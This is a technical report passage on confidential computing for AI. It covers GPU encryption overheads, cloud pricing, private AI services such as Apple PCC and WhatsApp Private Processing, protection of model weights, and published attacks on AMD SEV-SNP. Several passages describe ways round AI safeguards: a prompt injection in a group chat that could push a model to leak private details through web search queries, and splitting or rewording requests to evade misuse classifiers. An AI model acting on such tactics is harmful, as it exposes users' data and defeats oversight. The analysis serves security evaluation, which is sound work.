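The amount of data the GPUs exchange depends on how the developer divides the work.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of that layer's result. The GPUs must add these parts together, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before any of them can start the next layer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier has 80 layers, so it needs at least 80 all-reduces for every decode step.

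Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of weights ("experts") and use only a few for each token. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and a token's data goes only to the GPUs with the experts it needs. In data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the model and handles different requests. The copies exchange almost no data while answering users, but in training they have to combine their results after every step.

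Tensor parallelism therefore sends the most data over NVLink, and the GPUs often have to wait for that data. In the Llama model, each all-reduce involves 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 16 KB, per token. That makes each all-reduce about half a megabyte in a decode step for 32 users and 17 MB in prefill for a single 1,024-token prompt.

### How much encryption slows NVLink

Asad and Grunseid tested the links between four B200 GPUs. Encryption reduced bandwidth by 11–12% when the copy engines moved the data and by 18% when the GPU's cores did. It also raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The added delay affects expert parallelism most because it sends many small messages.

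They also tested NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanges among GPUs, and gave the loss as 10% for both kinds of exchange they tried. Their own bandwidth figures imply more:

- All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a loss of 29 ÷ 185, or about 16%.
- All-to-all, the exchange used in expert parallelism, fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, a loss of about 13%.

A whole model loses less than this because its GPUs spend much of their time computing.

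### Serving a model on four and eight GPUs

The main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. The model ran with tensor parallelism on the patched version of SGLang. Each run used 32 simultaneous requests, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies. Asad and Grunseid ran the test five times with confidential computing on and five times with it off, then repeated the whole comparison in a second session. The median throughput loss on eight GPUs was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other.

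On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, probably because fewer GPUs took part in each all-reduce. The four GPUs generated 94% as many tokens as all eight, so a company with eight would do better to run two copies of this model on four GPUs each, with or without confidential computing.

The loss also depended on the load. There was no measurable loss with up to 8 simultaneous requests, but it reached 5.4% with 64 or 128. Reply length made a bigger difference, as single runs with 32 requests on eight GPUs showed:

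| Reply length in tokens | Tokens per second, CC off | Tokens per second, CC on | Throughput lost | Extra time for 32 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% | 0.8 s |
| 512 | 2,301 | 2,068 | 10.1% | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 | 2,551 | 2,372 | 7.0% | 1.0 s |
| 2,048 | 2,531 | 2,504 | 1.1% | 0.3 s |

The last column follows from the others, since

time for 32 replies = 32 × reply length ÷ tokens per second

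For 256-token replies, this gives 4.8 seconds with confidential computing off and 5.6 seconds with it on. The extra time hardly changes as replies get longer, so most of it seems to be added once per request, and the delay per token is smaller for longer replies.

The 1.1% in the bottom row is probably too low. Repeated tests with the same settings added 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, in line with the other rows, so about 3% is a better estimate for replies of this length.

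Asad and Grunseid attribute the fixed delay mainly to encrypted all-reduces during prefill, but these can't easily account for all of it. At the bandwidths they measured on four GPUs, encryption makes an all-reduce take 19% longer. To add 0.8 seconds, all-reduces would have to take more than 4 of the 4.8 seconds, leaving almost no time for computing. Other delays probably contribute, such as submitting work to the GPU, which took about 31 microseconds per submission with eight GPUs.

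Their tests with longer prompts support the idea that tensor parallelism increases the performance loss. With 256-token replies, MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four GPUs with some tensor parallelism, and its loss rose from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B ran on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, and its loss fell from 11.1% to about 2%.

Percentages from the two models are hard to compare because Qwen was much slower to begin with, but the extra time for 32 replies shows the same contrast. It grew from 0.7 to 3.1 seconds with tensor parallelism and stayed between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds without it. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend expert and data parallelism for long prompts. The benefit would be greatest for workloads like that of an agent that reads a long contract and replies with a short command to a tool.

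### NVIDIA's test on the B300

In the headline of its own published B300 results, NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance. The test used SGLang with NVIDIA's patches and ran Qwen3.5-397B at one byte per weight, which makes the model too large for a single GPU. All replies were 1,024 tokens long.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
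|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen results reach 98%, and the average loss is 3.9%. NVIDIA accurately writes "up to 98%" in the text. The company says it measured time to first token but leaves it out of the table, a significant omission if the slowdown occurs mainly during prefill, as Asad and Grunseid believe.

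The two sets of results agree fairly well, though both come from companies that sell confidential computing and both used patched software.

### Training on eight GPUs

Training produces more traffic than serving. For each batch of examples, the GPUs calculate gradients, which are numbers that indicate how to adjust each weight, and they have to exchange data in both directions through the model. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s:

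| Model | Time per step, CC off | Time per step, CC on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

They put the slowdown at 10–13%, excluding FP8, and attribute all of it to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. At 13%, a training run that normally takes 30 days would take almost 34.

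Developers use FP8 because GPUs can do arithmetic faster with smaller numbers. Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger loss to FP8 shortening the computing but not the exchanges, so that encryption affects a larger share of each step. Their measurements don't fit this explanation well, because FP8 was slower than 16-bit training even with confidential computing off. Their advice to use 16-bit numbers is still right for this model, since 16-bit training was faster with confidential computing on or off.

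All of this training took place inside one server. Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs spread across many servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not test. Their results can't be extrapolated to training at that scale, because data leaving a server travels over a much slower connection than NVLink.

### Why an earlier study found far larger slowdowns

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that training steps took 8.7 times as long on average with four protected GPUs. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model, a step took 41.6 times as long.

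The researchers at the University of Southern California emulated the encryption with their own programs, which ran on the GPUs' ordinary cores, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs. By contrast, Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for this work, and Hopper's multi-GPU mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. The researchers checked their programs against a real H100 and came within 16%, but they used a single GPU, so the check provides little evidence about traffic between GPUs.

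Their analysis does explain why splitting data into many small exchanges is expensive. In the usual form of all-reduce, the GPUs pass pieces of data around a ring. With n GPUs this takes 2(n − 1) steps, and in each step every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Lee and colleagues count the sender's and receiver's work together as

number of cryptographic operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

where k is the number of all-reduces per training step and each operation includes a check against tampering. The training software normally starts many all-reduces early, so that GPUs can exchange some gradients while they calculate others. GPT-2 XL needed 142 of them, so with four GPUs the total was 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. The model also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computing to hide the delay.

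Increasing the size of each exchange from 44 to 430 MB cut the number of exchanges from 145 to 9. The step time for GPT-2 XL fell to three times normal on four GPUs and 1.6 times normal on two. Another method, which divides the weights among the GPUs instead of giving each a full copy, took 21% longer than normal on two GPUs.

The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* repeats the larger figure, a 41.6-fold slowdown, without this context and presents it as a measurement of real confidential GPUs.

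### Loading weights and moving the KV cache

The weights have to cross PCIe before the model can answer anything. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted copies to one B200 and 51.6 GB per second without encryption. But they also give 3.5 GB per second for encrypted copies elsewhere in the same paper and don't reconcile the two figures. Dividing the size of the data by each speed gives:

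| Speed of the link | 140 GB of weights | 40 GiB KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unprotected | 2.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 10 GB/s, protected | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| 3.5 GB/s, protected | 40 s | 12.3 s |

The encryption software may account for part of the gap between the two protected speeds. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) recommends version 3.5.0 or newer of the OpenSSL library because it encrypts faster on recent CPUs. The lower speed is close to NVIDIA's figure of 4 GB per second for Hopper.

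Adding CPU cores doesn't help, because the driver encrypts the data for each GPU on about one core. In Asad and Grunseid's test, 4 threads were no faster than one, and 16 threads slowed copies to the GPU to 5.4 GB per second. But each GPU has its own encrypted session, so a model split over two GPUs should load in about half the time. If the disk or network delivers the weights more slowly than 10 GB per second, encrypting PCIe traffic may not lengthen loading.

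A delay of 14 seconds matters little when a service loads its model once and then runs for weeks, but it matters when the service keeps changing models. In the H100 tests by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, where the server swapped three models in and out, 50% of requests finished within 40 seconds with confidential computing, compared with 70% without it. With a limit of 80 seconds, more than 90% finished in both cases. The GPU processed each batch at the same rate either way, so the difference came from loading.

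Offloading has the same problem. Suppose the invoice agent has a 40 GiB cache and is waiting an hour for a supplier's reply. The server could move the cache to host memory and use the GPU for another user, but each move would take 4.3 seconds instead of 0.8. Servers that run short of GPU memory may move caches constantly. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that confidential computing reduced performance by 33–53% when vLLM moved KV caches in and out of the GPU for OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model.

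PipeLLM predicts which data the server will need and encrypts it in advance, using several CPU threads. Its predictions were almost always right, but data still moved at about 40 GB per second instead of 64. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping weights and caches on the GPU, which is sensible but means paying for enough GPU memory to hold them.

### Sending data to GPUs in other servers

Many AI clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to that machine's GPU, with encryption on both PCIe links.

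Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research that measured transfer speeds of about 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. At those speeds, a 40 GiB cache would take 14 seconds to transfer instead of 1.1. The machines also have to encrypt their network traffic, which can add a lot of overhead.

This is a particular problem for services that run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. Operators separate them because arithmetic speed limits prefill while memory speed limits decode, so each phase benefits from different hardware or a different number of GPUs. But the decode GPU can't start until it receives the KV cache. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) points out that with long contexts, this transfer increasingly dominates the time to first token, even on ordinary machines.

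Nobody seems to have published a full test of this arrangement with confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe it as harder than on ordinary machines but did not measure it. For now, an operator with long contexts would probably do better to keep both phases on the same server. The TDISP standard should allow direct transfers once both the GPU and the network card support it.

### Starting a confidential machine

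Confidential virtual machines also take longer to start, because the processor has to generate a key, encrypt the initial memory and measure its contents. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) measured a boot time of 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary virtual machine. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites larger increases, of up to 231% on AMD SEV-SNP and 394% on Intel TDX.

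Attesting the virtual machine and its GPU then added 1.16 seconds for Schambach and colleagues, whose verifier was on the same server, and 8.3 seconds for Bodea and colleagues, who used a service over HTTPS.

With these figures, a machine using encryption would need about 23–31 seconds to boot, pass attestation and copy the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 10 GB per second. An ordinary machine would need about 6 seconds to boot and copy the weights. These totals are rough because the figures come from different machines and leave out reading the disk and starting the serving program. The delay is unimportant for an agent that runs all week, but it matters to a company that starts machines when traffic rises.

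Operators can also cause an unnecessary restart. NVIDIA's driver normally shuts down the GPU session when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode this destroys the session keys, and the GPU then has to reset and wipe itself before it can accept new ones. NVIDIA tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded.

### Features and tools that stop working

NVIDIA's guide lists several other features that confidential mode doesn't support. These include Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a large GPU into smaller ones, and Multi-Process Service, which helps several programs share a GPU efficiently. A company with a few small models may therefore have to rent more GPUs.

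Multicast, which sends the same data to several GPUs at once, doesn't work either, so Asad and Grunseid had to adapt one of the faster all-reduce routines to run without it.

Developers also lose their usual way to find out why a model is slow. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiling tool, still starts in confidential mode, but it can't trace what happens on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid suggest profiling the CPU side and measuring total throughput. The GPU's development mode allows closer inspection, but it turns the protection off, so developers may not see the delays that protection causes.

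NVIDIA says a fault in older versions of the QEMU virtualisation program requires the host server to have twice as much memory as its virtual machines can use.

### What cloud providers charge

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an on-demand surcharge for confidential computing of about $0.98 per hour for each H100, plus small amounts for processor cores and memory. The surcharge totals $1.10 per hour for Google's single-H100 machine, which has 26 virtual cores and 234 GiB of memory. That is about 10% of the ordinary machine's price, which CloudOptimo's *a3 highgpu 1g vs a3 highgpu 8g*, a third-party comparison, lists as $8,076 per month, or about $11.06 per hour.

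A customer can't buy it on those terms, though. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* says confidential H100s are available only as spot machines or through its flex-start scheme. The surcharges for these are lower, at about $0.44 and $0.51 per hour. Google can reclaim spot machines, so they are a poor choice for an agent that has to run without interruption.

Microsoft's Azure may charge nothing extra for confidential machines. CloudPrice, another third-party price tracker, lists the confidential H100 machine (*Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*) and the ordinary version (*Standard NC40ads H100 v5*) at the same price of $6.98 per hour in the East US 2 region. The confidential machine costs more in some other regions, such as Central US, where it is $7.89 per hour.

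A customer has to consider the price together with the lost speed:

relative cost per token = (1 + surcharge) ÷ (1 − throughput loss)

With a 10% surcharge and a 3% loss of throughput, each token costs 13% more. With the same loss but no surcharge, each token costs 3% more. With the surcharge and an unpatched serving program that loses 39% of its throughput, each token costs 80% more.

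## Who runs AI models this way today, and what do they protect?

Apple, Meta and Google run consumer AI features on protected servers, and Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, offers its customers a similar service. All four aim to hide users' prompts, even from themselves. There is much less public evidence of anyone using the technology to protect a model's weights from the owner of the machines.

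### Four services in late 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It started in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple added a version on Google Cloud for the hardest tasks, including running agents that use tools, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The new version runs on Intel CPUs with TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan security chip checks how each machine starts.

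Google launched Private AI Compute for its Pixel phones in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that phones connect to AMD servers protected by SEV-SNP, and that Google's Gemini models run behind those servers on TPUs, the company's own AI chips.

Meta uses Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. According to PPC Land, in 2026 Meta built Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI, on the same system. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted runs Cohere's models for business customers, whose software encrypts each request directly to the TEE. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the hardware and the checks but not what the service keeps afterwards.

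| Service | What it protects, and from whom | Hardware | Type of isolation | Kept after a request | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Prompts, from Apple | Apple's own chips | Locked-down servers that run only Apple's published software | No user data | Published software, a public log and a test version of the server |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Prompts, from Apple and Google; the weights are behind the same barriers | Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | CPU memory encryption, NVIDIA's confidential mode, and limits on all host software | No user data | Apple has promised published software and access to live research servers |
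| Meta Private Processing | Prompts, from Meta and its partners | AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 | CPU memory encryption; access barriers around plaintext GPU memory | No messages | Program files, for eligible researchers, and a log at Cloudflare |
| Google Private AI Compute | Prompts, from Google | AMD SEV-SNP, TPUs | CPU memory encryption; access restrictions on the TPUs | Nothing so far, but Google plans an encrypted memory | Audit results and a public record of server software |
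| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and replies, from Cohere and the cloud operator; the weights are behind the same barriers | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA GPUs | CPU memory encryption and NVIDIA's confidential mode | Not stated in the primer | Customers can check the machine through Intel's attestation service |

Apple gives outsiders the most material to examine. It lets anyone test a virtual copy of its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server software, as described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher used this copy to find a flaw in PCC and received $150,000. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of how it provisions its servers, which is a narrower subject than whether the software keeps prompts private.

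On Google Cloud, Apple tries not to depend on any one company's hardware. For components that could leak user data, attestation needs at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so one stolen signing key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. NVIDIA's claim that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data goes too far. Users still have to trust the software Apple approves, and Apple itself says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing.

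Google's service was harder to check at launch, when Google offered an outside audit and promised deeper verification later. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days on the audit. According to The Hacker News (2025), it found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' network addresses could sometimes reveal who the users were. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from so many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

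The TPUs were a bigger gap. According to elsiejang1, a Google representative said at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. The secrecy of a prompt on a TPU therefore depended on restrictions that Google imposed on itself, such as preventing anyone from opening a command shell there.

In September 2026 Google published new audit results and a tamper-proof record of its server software. It also announced a persistent memory, described in Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Each user will have an encrypted database whose keys stay on the user's own devices. To answer a request, a TEE will decrypt what it needs, save any new context and encrypt the database again. If it works as planned, it will give long-term agent memory a kind of protection that has so far only been demonstrated in research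 systems.

### How WhatsApp hides messages from Meta

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the fullest account of any of these services. Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of 200 unread messages in a family group.

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
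2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to Fastly, an internet company. Fastly sees the phone's network address but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without the address, checks the credential and picks a server.
3. The phone checks the server's attestation evidence, including a signature from Cloudflare, another internet company, showing that the software is in its log.
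4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only the phone and the chosen TEE hold.
5. A program called the orchestrator decrypts the messages inside one confidential virtual machine and sends them to a model in another over a second attested connection.
6. The orchestrator returns the summary, and the service discards the messages.

The anonymous credential and the relay prevent Meta from sending a particular person to a particular server. Suppose an attacker has broken into one of 1,000 servers. If the attacker could steer traffic, all of the victim's requests would go there. With random selection, each session has a 0.1% chance of reaching that server. This protects an occasional user better than a frequent one, whose chance of reaching it at least once in 100 sessions is

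1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

For some features, the phone sends its messages directly to the chosen server, which may reveal the phone's network address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection from a minimum number of servers and on strict limits on retries.

Keeping nothing between requests takes extra computing time. The phone has to send the whole conversation again with each new message, and the model server has to rebuild the KV cache from the beginning. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the server processes 27,500 tokens over a ten-exchange conversation instead of 5,000.

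Meta acknowledges that data is in plaintext in the H100's memory and on NVLink. It argues that the chip packaging and the speed of these connections make them hard to tap, and that nobody sells equipment to record NVLink traffic. But a government could build its own.

Eligible researchers can inspect the program files but not the models or the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). They can look for code that copies messages out of the TEE, but can't read everything that influences the model's answers. Cloudflare's log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

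Web search is the largest deliberate gap in this protection. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query, which leaves the TEE in plaintext and goes through Meta's servers to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But the 500 characters allowed per prompt are enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. Meta also says that prompt injection can't expose data because these features share nothing with outsiders, which is hard to reconcile with web search. A malicious message in a family group chat might cause the model to put private details into a query.

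Two outside firms reviewed the system in 2025. NCC Group (2025) confirmed that the servers don't keep user data after processing and concluded that targeted attacks were infeasible, as long as Meta doesn't collude with a partner such as Fastly or Cloudflare. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One was that the system accepted old attestation evidence. In the current design, the phone sends a fresh nonce, which should prevent old evidence from being reused but doesn't prevent the later attacks on attested TLS that SC Media reported.

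### How the problem changes when the secret is a model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed their 2025 system mainly to protect weights. A developer might want to serve its best model from a data centre in another country, where a local company employs the staff and the government could order them to cooperate with its intelligence service. elsiejang1 points out that the design would suit this case because it assumes the attacker fully controls every machine, including the hosts that run the TEEs.

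Because the developer writes the software itself, it doesn't need the public log or the relay that WhatsApp users depend on. Its own key service can check the attestation evidence before releasing the weights.

Spreading the work over many servers, which helps to protect WhatsApp users, has the opposite effect here. Every server holds the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. If each of 1,000 servers had an independent 0.1% chance of a successful break-in during a year, the chance of losing the model would be

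1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

Discarding data after each request doesn't protect the weights either, because they have to stay in memory for as long as the service runs. An attacker who breaks into a WhatsApp server for an hour gets an hour of its users' messages, but an attacker in the foreign data centre might be able to copy the whole model in that time.

The preferred version of the design uses accelerators with built-in confidential computing, such as NVIDIA's. For chips without it, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that connects a protected CPU to an ordinary accelerator. They admit that the fallback isn't completely secure and may leak information through side channels such as timing. A developer with valuable weights would do better to keep them off chips that need the fallback.

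PCC on Google Cloud is probably the closest public example of this arrangement. Apple's models run in Google's buildings, on machines that Google's staff shouldn't be able to inspect. But Apple presents the barriers as protection for users' data, and it built these models with Google's help, so Google may have less reason to steal them than most operators would. Cohere's weights are in a similar position when its vault runs on a cloud company's hardware.

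### What frontier developers have said and done about their own weights

Anthropic contributed public research by helping to write the design, but it doesn't appear to have said that it serves its Claude models this way.

In a May 2024 blog post, OpenAI put confidential computing for accelerators first in its list of security measures for advanced AI. It called for the protection to extend beyond the CPU "and into AI accelerators themselves", as quoted by elsiejang1. The post doesn't show whether OpenAI was running its own models this way.

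Google DeepMind came closer to a commitment. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, also from May 2024, listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest security level, which it described as roughly comparable to RAND's SL5. But listing the measure under a future security level doesn't show that Google DeepMind has adopted it.

No public document appears to show any of these three developers running its leading models under confidential computing in production. They may do so without announcing it, but the range of chips they use would make confidential computing difficult. For example, Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Google's TPUs, and around the beginning of 2026 only the NVIDIA chips had the protection built in.

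That began to change in November 2026 with the TPU 8tx. AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, in a statement carried in IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). Google says the system isolates sensitive data and model weights during use. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the AMD processor checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Direct access would avoid the bounce buffers that have slowed NVIDIA's GPUs.

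AMD describes the data as encrypted in host memory and in transit, with "hardware isolation" while the TPU runs. The TPU's own memory may therefore hold plaintext, as the H100's does. TechRadar notes that important security details are still unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Google is marketing the TPU 8tx to businesses and governments, so the announcement doesn't show that Google protects Gemini's weights this way.

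### Looking for misuse when nobody can read the prompts

AI companies usually look for misuse by running classifiers on prompts and having staff read flagged conversations. Staff can connect suspicious requests from the same account, close the account, and use what they learn to improve the classifiers. On a service like Meta's, staff can't read the prompts or link them to an account, and there are no old conversations to search.

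Meta runs some checks inside the TEE instead, using models that classify the text they receive. Its log covers the "integrity rules" that set thresholds for these checks. Meta also conceals how much data passes between the orchestrator and the classifiers so that employees can't infer what a classifier decided. The white paper doesn't explain what happens when a request fails a check. The system could refuse to answer, but the design would prevent it from identifying the user to Meta's staff.

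This weakens safety. Someone planning an attack could spread the work over fifty harmless-looking questions, and a service that forgets each conversation would check every one separately. An attacker could also keep rewording a blocked request until the classifier let it through, whereas repeated attempts might attract attention on an ordinary service. If an attack did happen, investigators couldn't find out what the model had told the attacker, and the developer couldn't use the conversation to fix the weakness.

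But human review exposes many innocent people's conversations. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it would flag 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. For each dangerous conversation, staff would have to read roughly a thousand innocent ones, some of them about illness, debt or abuse at home. A dishonest employee, a hacker or a government could also use any channel that lets flagged conversations out of the TEE.

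An in-TEE classifier creates a smaller version of the same problem, because an operator could retrain it to look for political opinions instead of weapons. Publishing the rules would help users detect this but would also help attackers avoid the classifier. As a compromise, Meta puts hashes of the integrity models in the reports that users can export. Two users can compare hashes to confirm that Meta applied the same models to both, without seeing how the models work.

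Providers can recover some oversight without reading prompts. Meta's anonymous credentials work only a limited number of times, so Meta can restrict how often each person uses the service. This should slow down repeated attempts to get past a classifier and the large number of queries needed for distillation. A provider could also stop issuing credentials to anyone whose requests the classifier had blocked several times. That would reveal which accounts had set off the classifier, which Meta's design currently hides, but not what their owners had written.

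Google's planned memory could help detect harmful requests spread over many conversations. A classifier inside the TEE could examine the stored context and the latest question without revealing either to Google. Google hasn't announced such a check, and users might object to having their private memory searched for evidence against them.

Business services have an easier solution. A company that uses Cohere's vault has every prompt in plaintext before its software encrypts it, so it can keep records and investigate its employees. This doesn't help if the company itself is misusing the model.

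How much human review a consumer service needs depends on what its model can do. A model that summarises family messages can do little harm, so checks inside the TEE are probably enough. The case for human review is stronger for a model that could give expert help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A provider could remove those abilities from its private service and offer them only to identified customers who agree to monitoring.

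## How has the protection been broken?

In laboratories, researchers have read the memory of confidential virtual machines on both AMD's and Intel's processors and forged attestation reports on both. Some of the attacks need only control of the host's software, which every cloud operator has. Others also need a few minutes of physical access to the machine and a small circuit board. Nearly all of them target the CPU, but they matter just as much for a model that runs on a GPU, because its weights pass through the CPU's memory first.

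### Attacks that use only the host's software

AMD and Intel designed their confidential virtual machines to withstand a malicious hypervisor and boot firmware. An attack that succeeds through either one therefore defeats the main protection these products are meant to provide.

Several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP target the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table is stored in main memory, so it has to protect its own pages as well as the customers'. It can't do that until the AMD Secure Processor has filled it in, each time the machine starts.

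*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich, describes an attack at this point. Data moves between the parts of an AMD chip over an internal network called Infinity Fabric, and the motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes. The researchers changed the firmware so that the Secure Processor's writes never reached the table. SEV-SNP still reported a normal start, but the hypervisor could change memory that the table should have protected.

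They used this access in two ways. First, they switched a customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor have the virtual machine's memory decrypted. Tom's Hardware points out that this worked after attestation, when a customer would already have checked the machine and sent secrets to it. Second, they forged attestation reports, so that a malicious program passed as an approved one. The attack succeeded every time and required no code inside the victim's machine.

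AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54510, with a severity of 5.9 out of 10. The score is based on a high impact on the integrity of the customer's machine and no impact on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the hypervisor read memory, so model owners have reason to treat the flaw as more serious than its score suggests.

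AMD also lists the minimum firmware version that an owner's attestation policy should require. This check is useful even though the attack forges reports, because a vulnerable machine still shouldn't be able to sign with the key for newer firmware.

*Mior* (2026), a later attack from ETH Zurich, targeted the same table in a different way. The researchers redirected the Secure Processor's reads as well as its writes to a device they controlled, so the start-up checks passed while part of the table stayed empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they then read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also forged a report. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the attacker never needs to see the ciphertext.

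Mior requires a PCIe device such as a graphics card. That is probably little obstacle on an AI server, which already contains several.

Two related attacks show that the problem can be exploited in more than one way. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the table with a single malicious write during start-up, then enabled debug mode and bypassed attestation. *Staleus* (2026) made the Secure Processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory, which let a hypervisor forge a virtual machine's control data. AMD can fix each flaw separately, but four such attacks between October 2025 and November 2026 suggest that other flaws remain.

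**StackWarp** exploits a circuit in AMD's chips that quickly updates the stack pointer, a value programs use to keep track of their current work. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany found that a hypervisor could shift this pointer inside a protected virtual machine. They used this to get past password checks and run their own code in the victim's operating system, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

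The StackWarp researchers also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. The key leaked through a failure of integrity, since StackWarp doesn't decrypt any memory. AMD rated the flaw 4.6, or medium severity. The researchers suggest installing the updates and, on machines with especially high integrity requirements, also turning off hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one core.

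**Skyfall** reads data that the processor leaves behind. When a hypervisor deliberately causes a virtual machine's start to fail, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache without the usual clean-up. *SKYFALL* builds on a group of AMD flaws from 2025 and exploits gaps in their fixes. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. They made the key easier to recover by changing the victim's operating system to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could cause this pause from outside with a known technique.

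| Attack | Access needed besides the hypervisor | What failed | Processors | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Boot firmware | Set-up of the page ownership table | Tested on Zen 5; AMD lists fixes for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Server firmware released in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Boot firmware and a PCIe device | Set-up of the page ownership table | Tested on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
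| StackWarp | A program on the same core as the victim | Integrity of the stack pointer | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode released in July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | None | Clean-up of data in the cache | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

Customers can't tell from a firmware release date when their own machines will be safe, because AMD gives platform firmware to server makers, who turn it into updates that cloud providers then have to install. Mior became public in mid-November 2026, a few weeks before AMD planned to supply the platform firmware for it.

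The Mior researchers note that their attack gives an operator nothing new against an ordinary virtual machine, which already trusts its host. A customer whose confidential machine's protection fails is therefore as exposed as any ordinary cloud customer. The harm comes from having sent something, such as a valuable model, that the customer would never have put on an ordinary rented machine.

### Is Intel's TDX safer?

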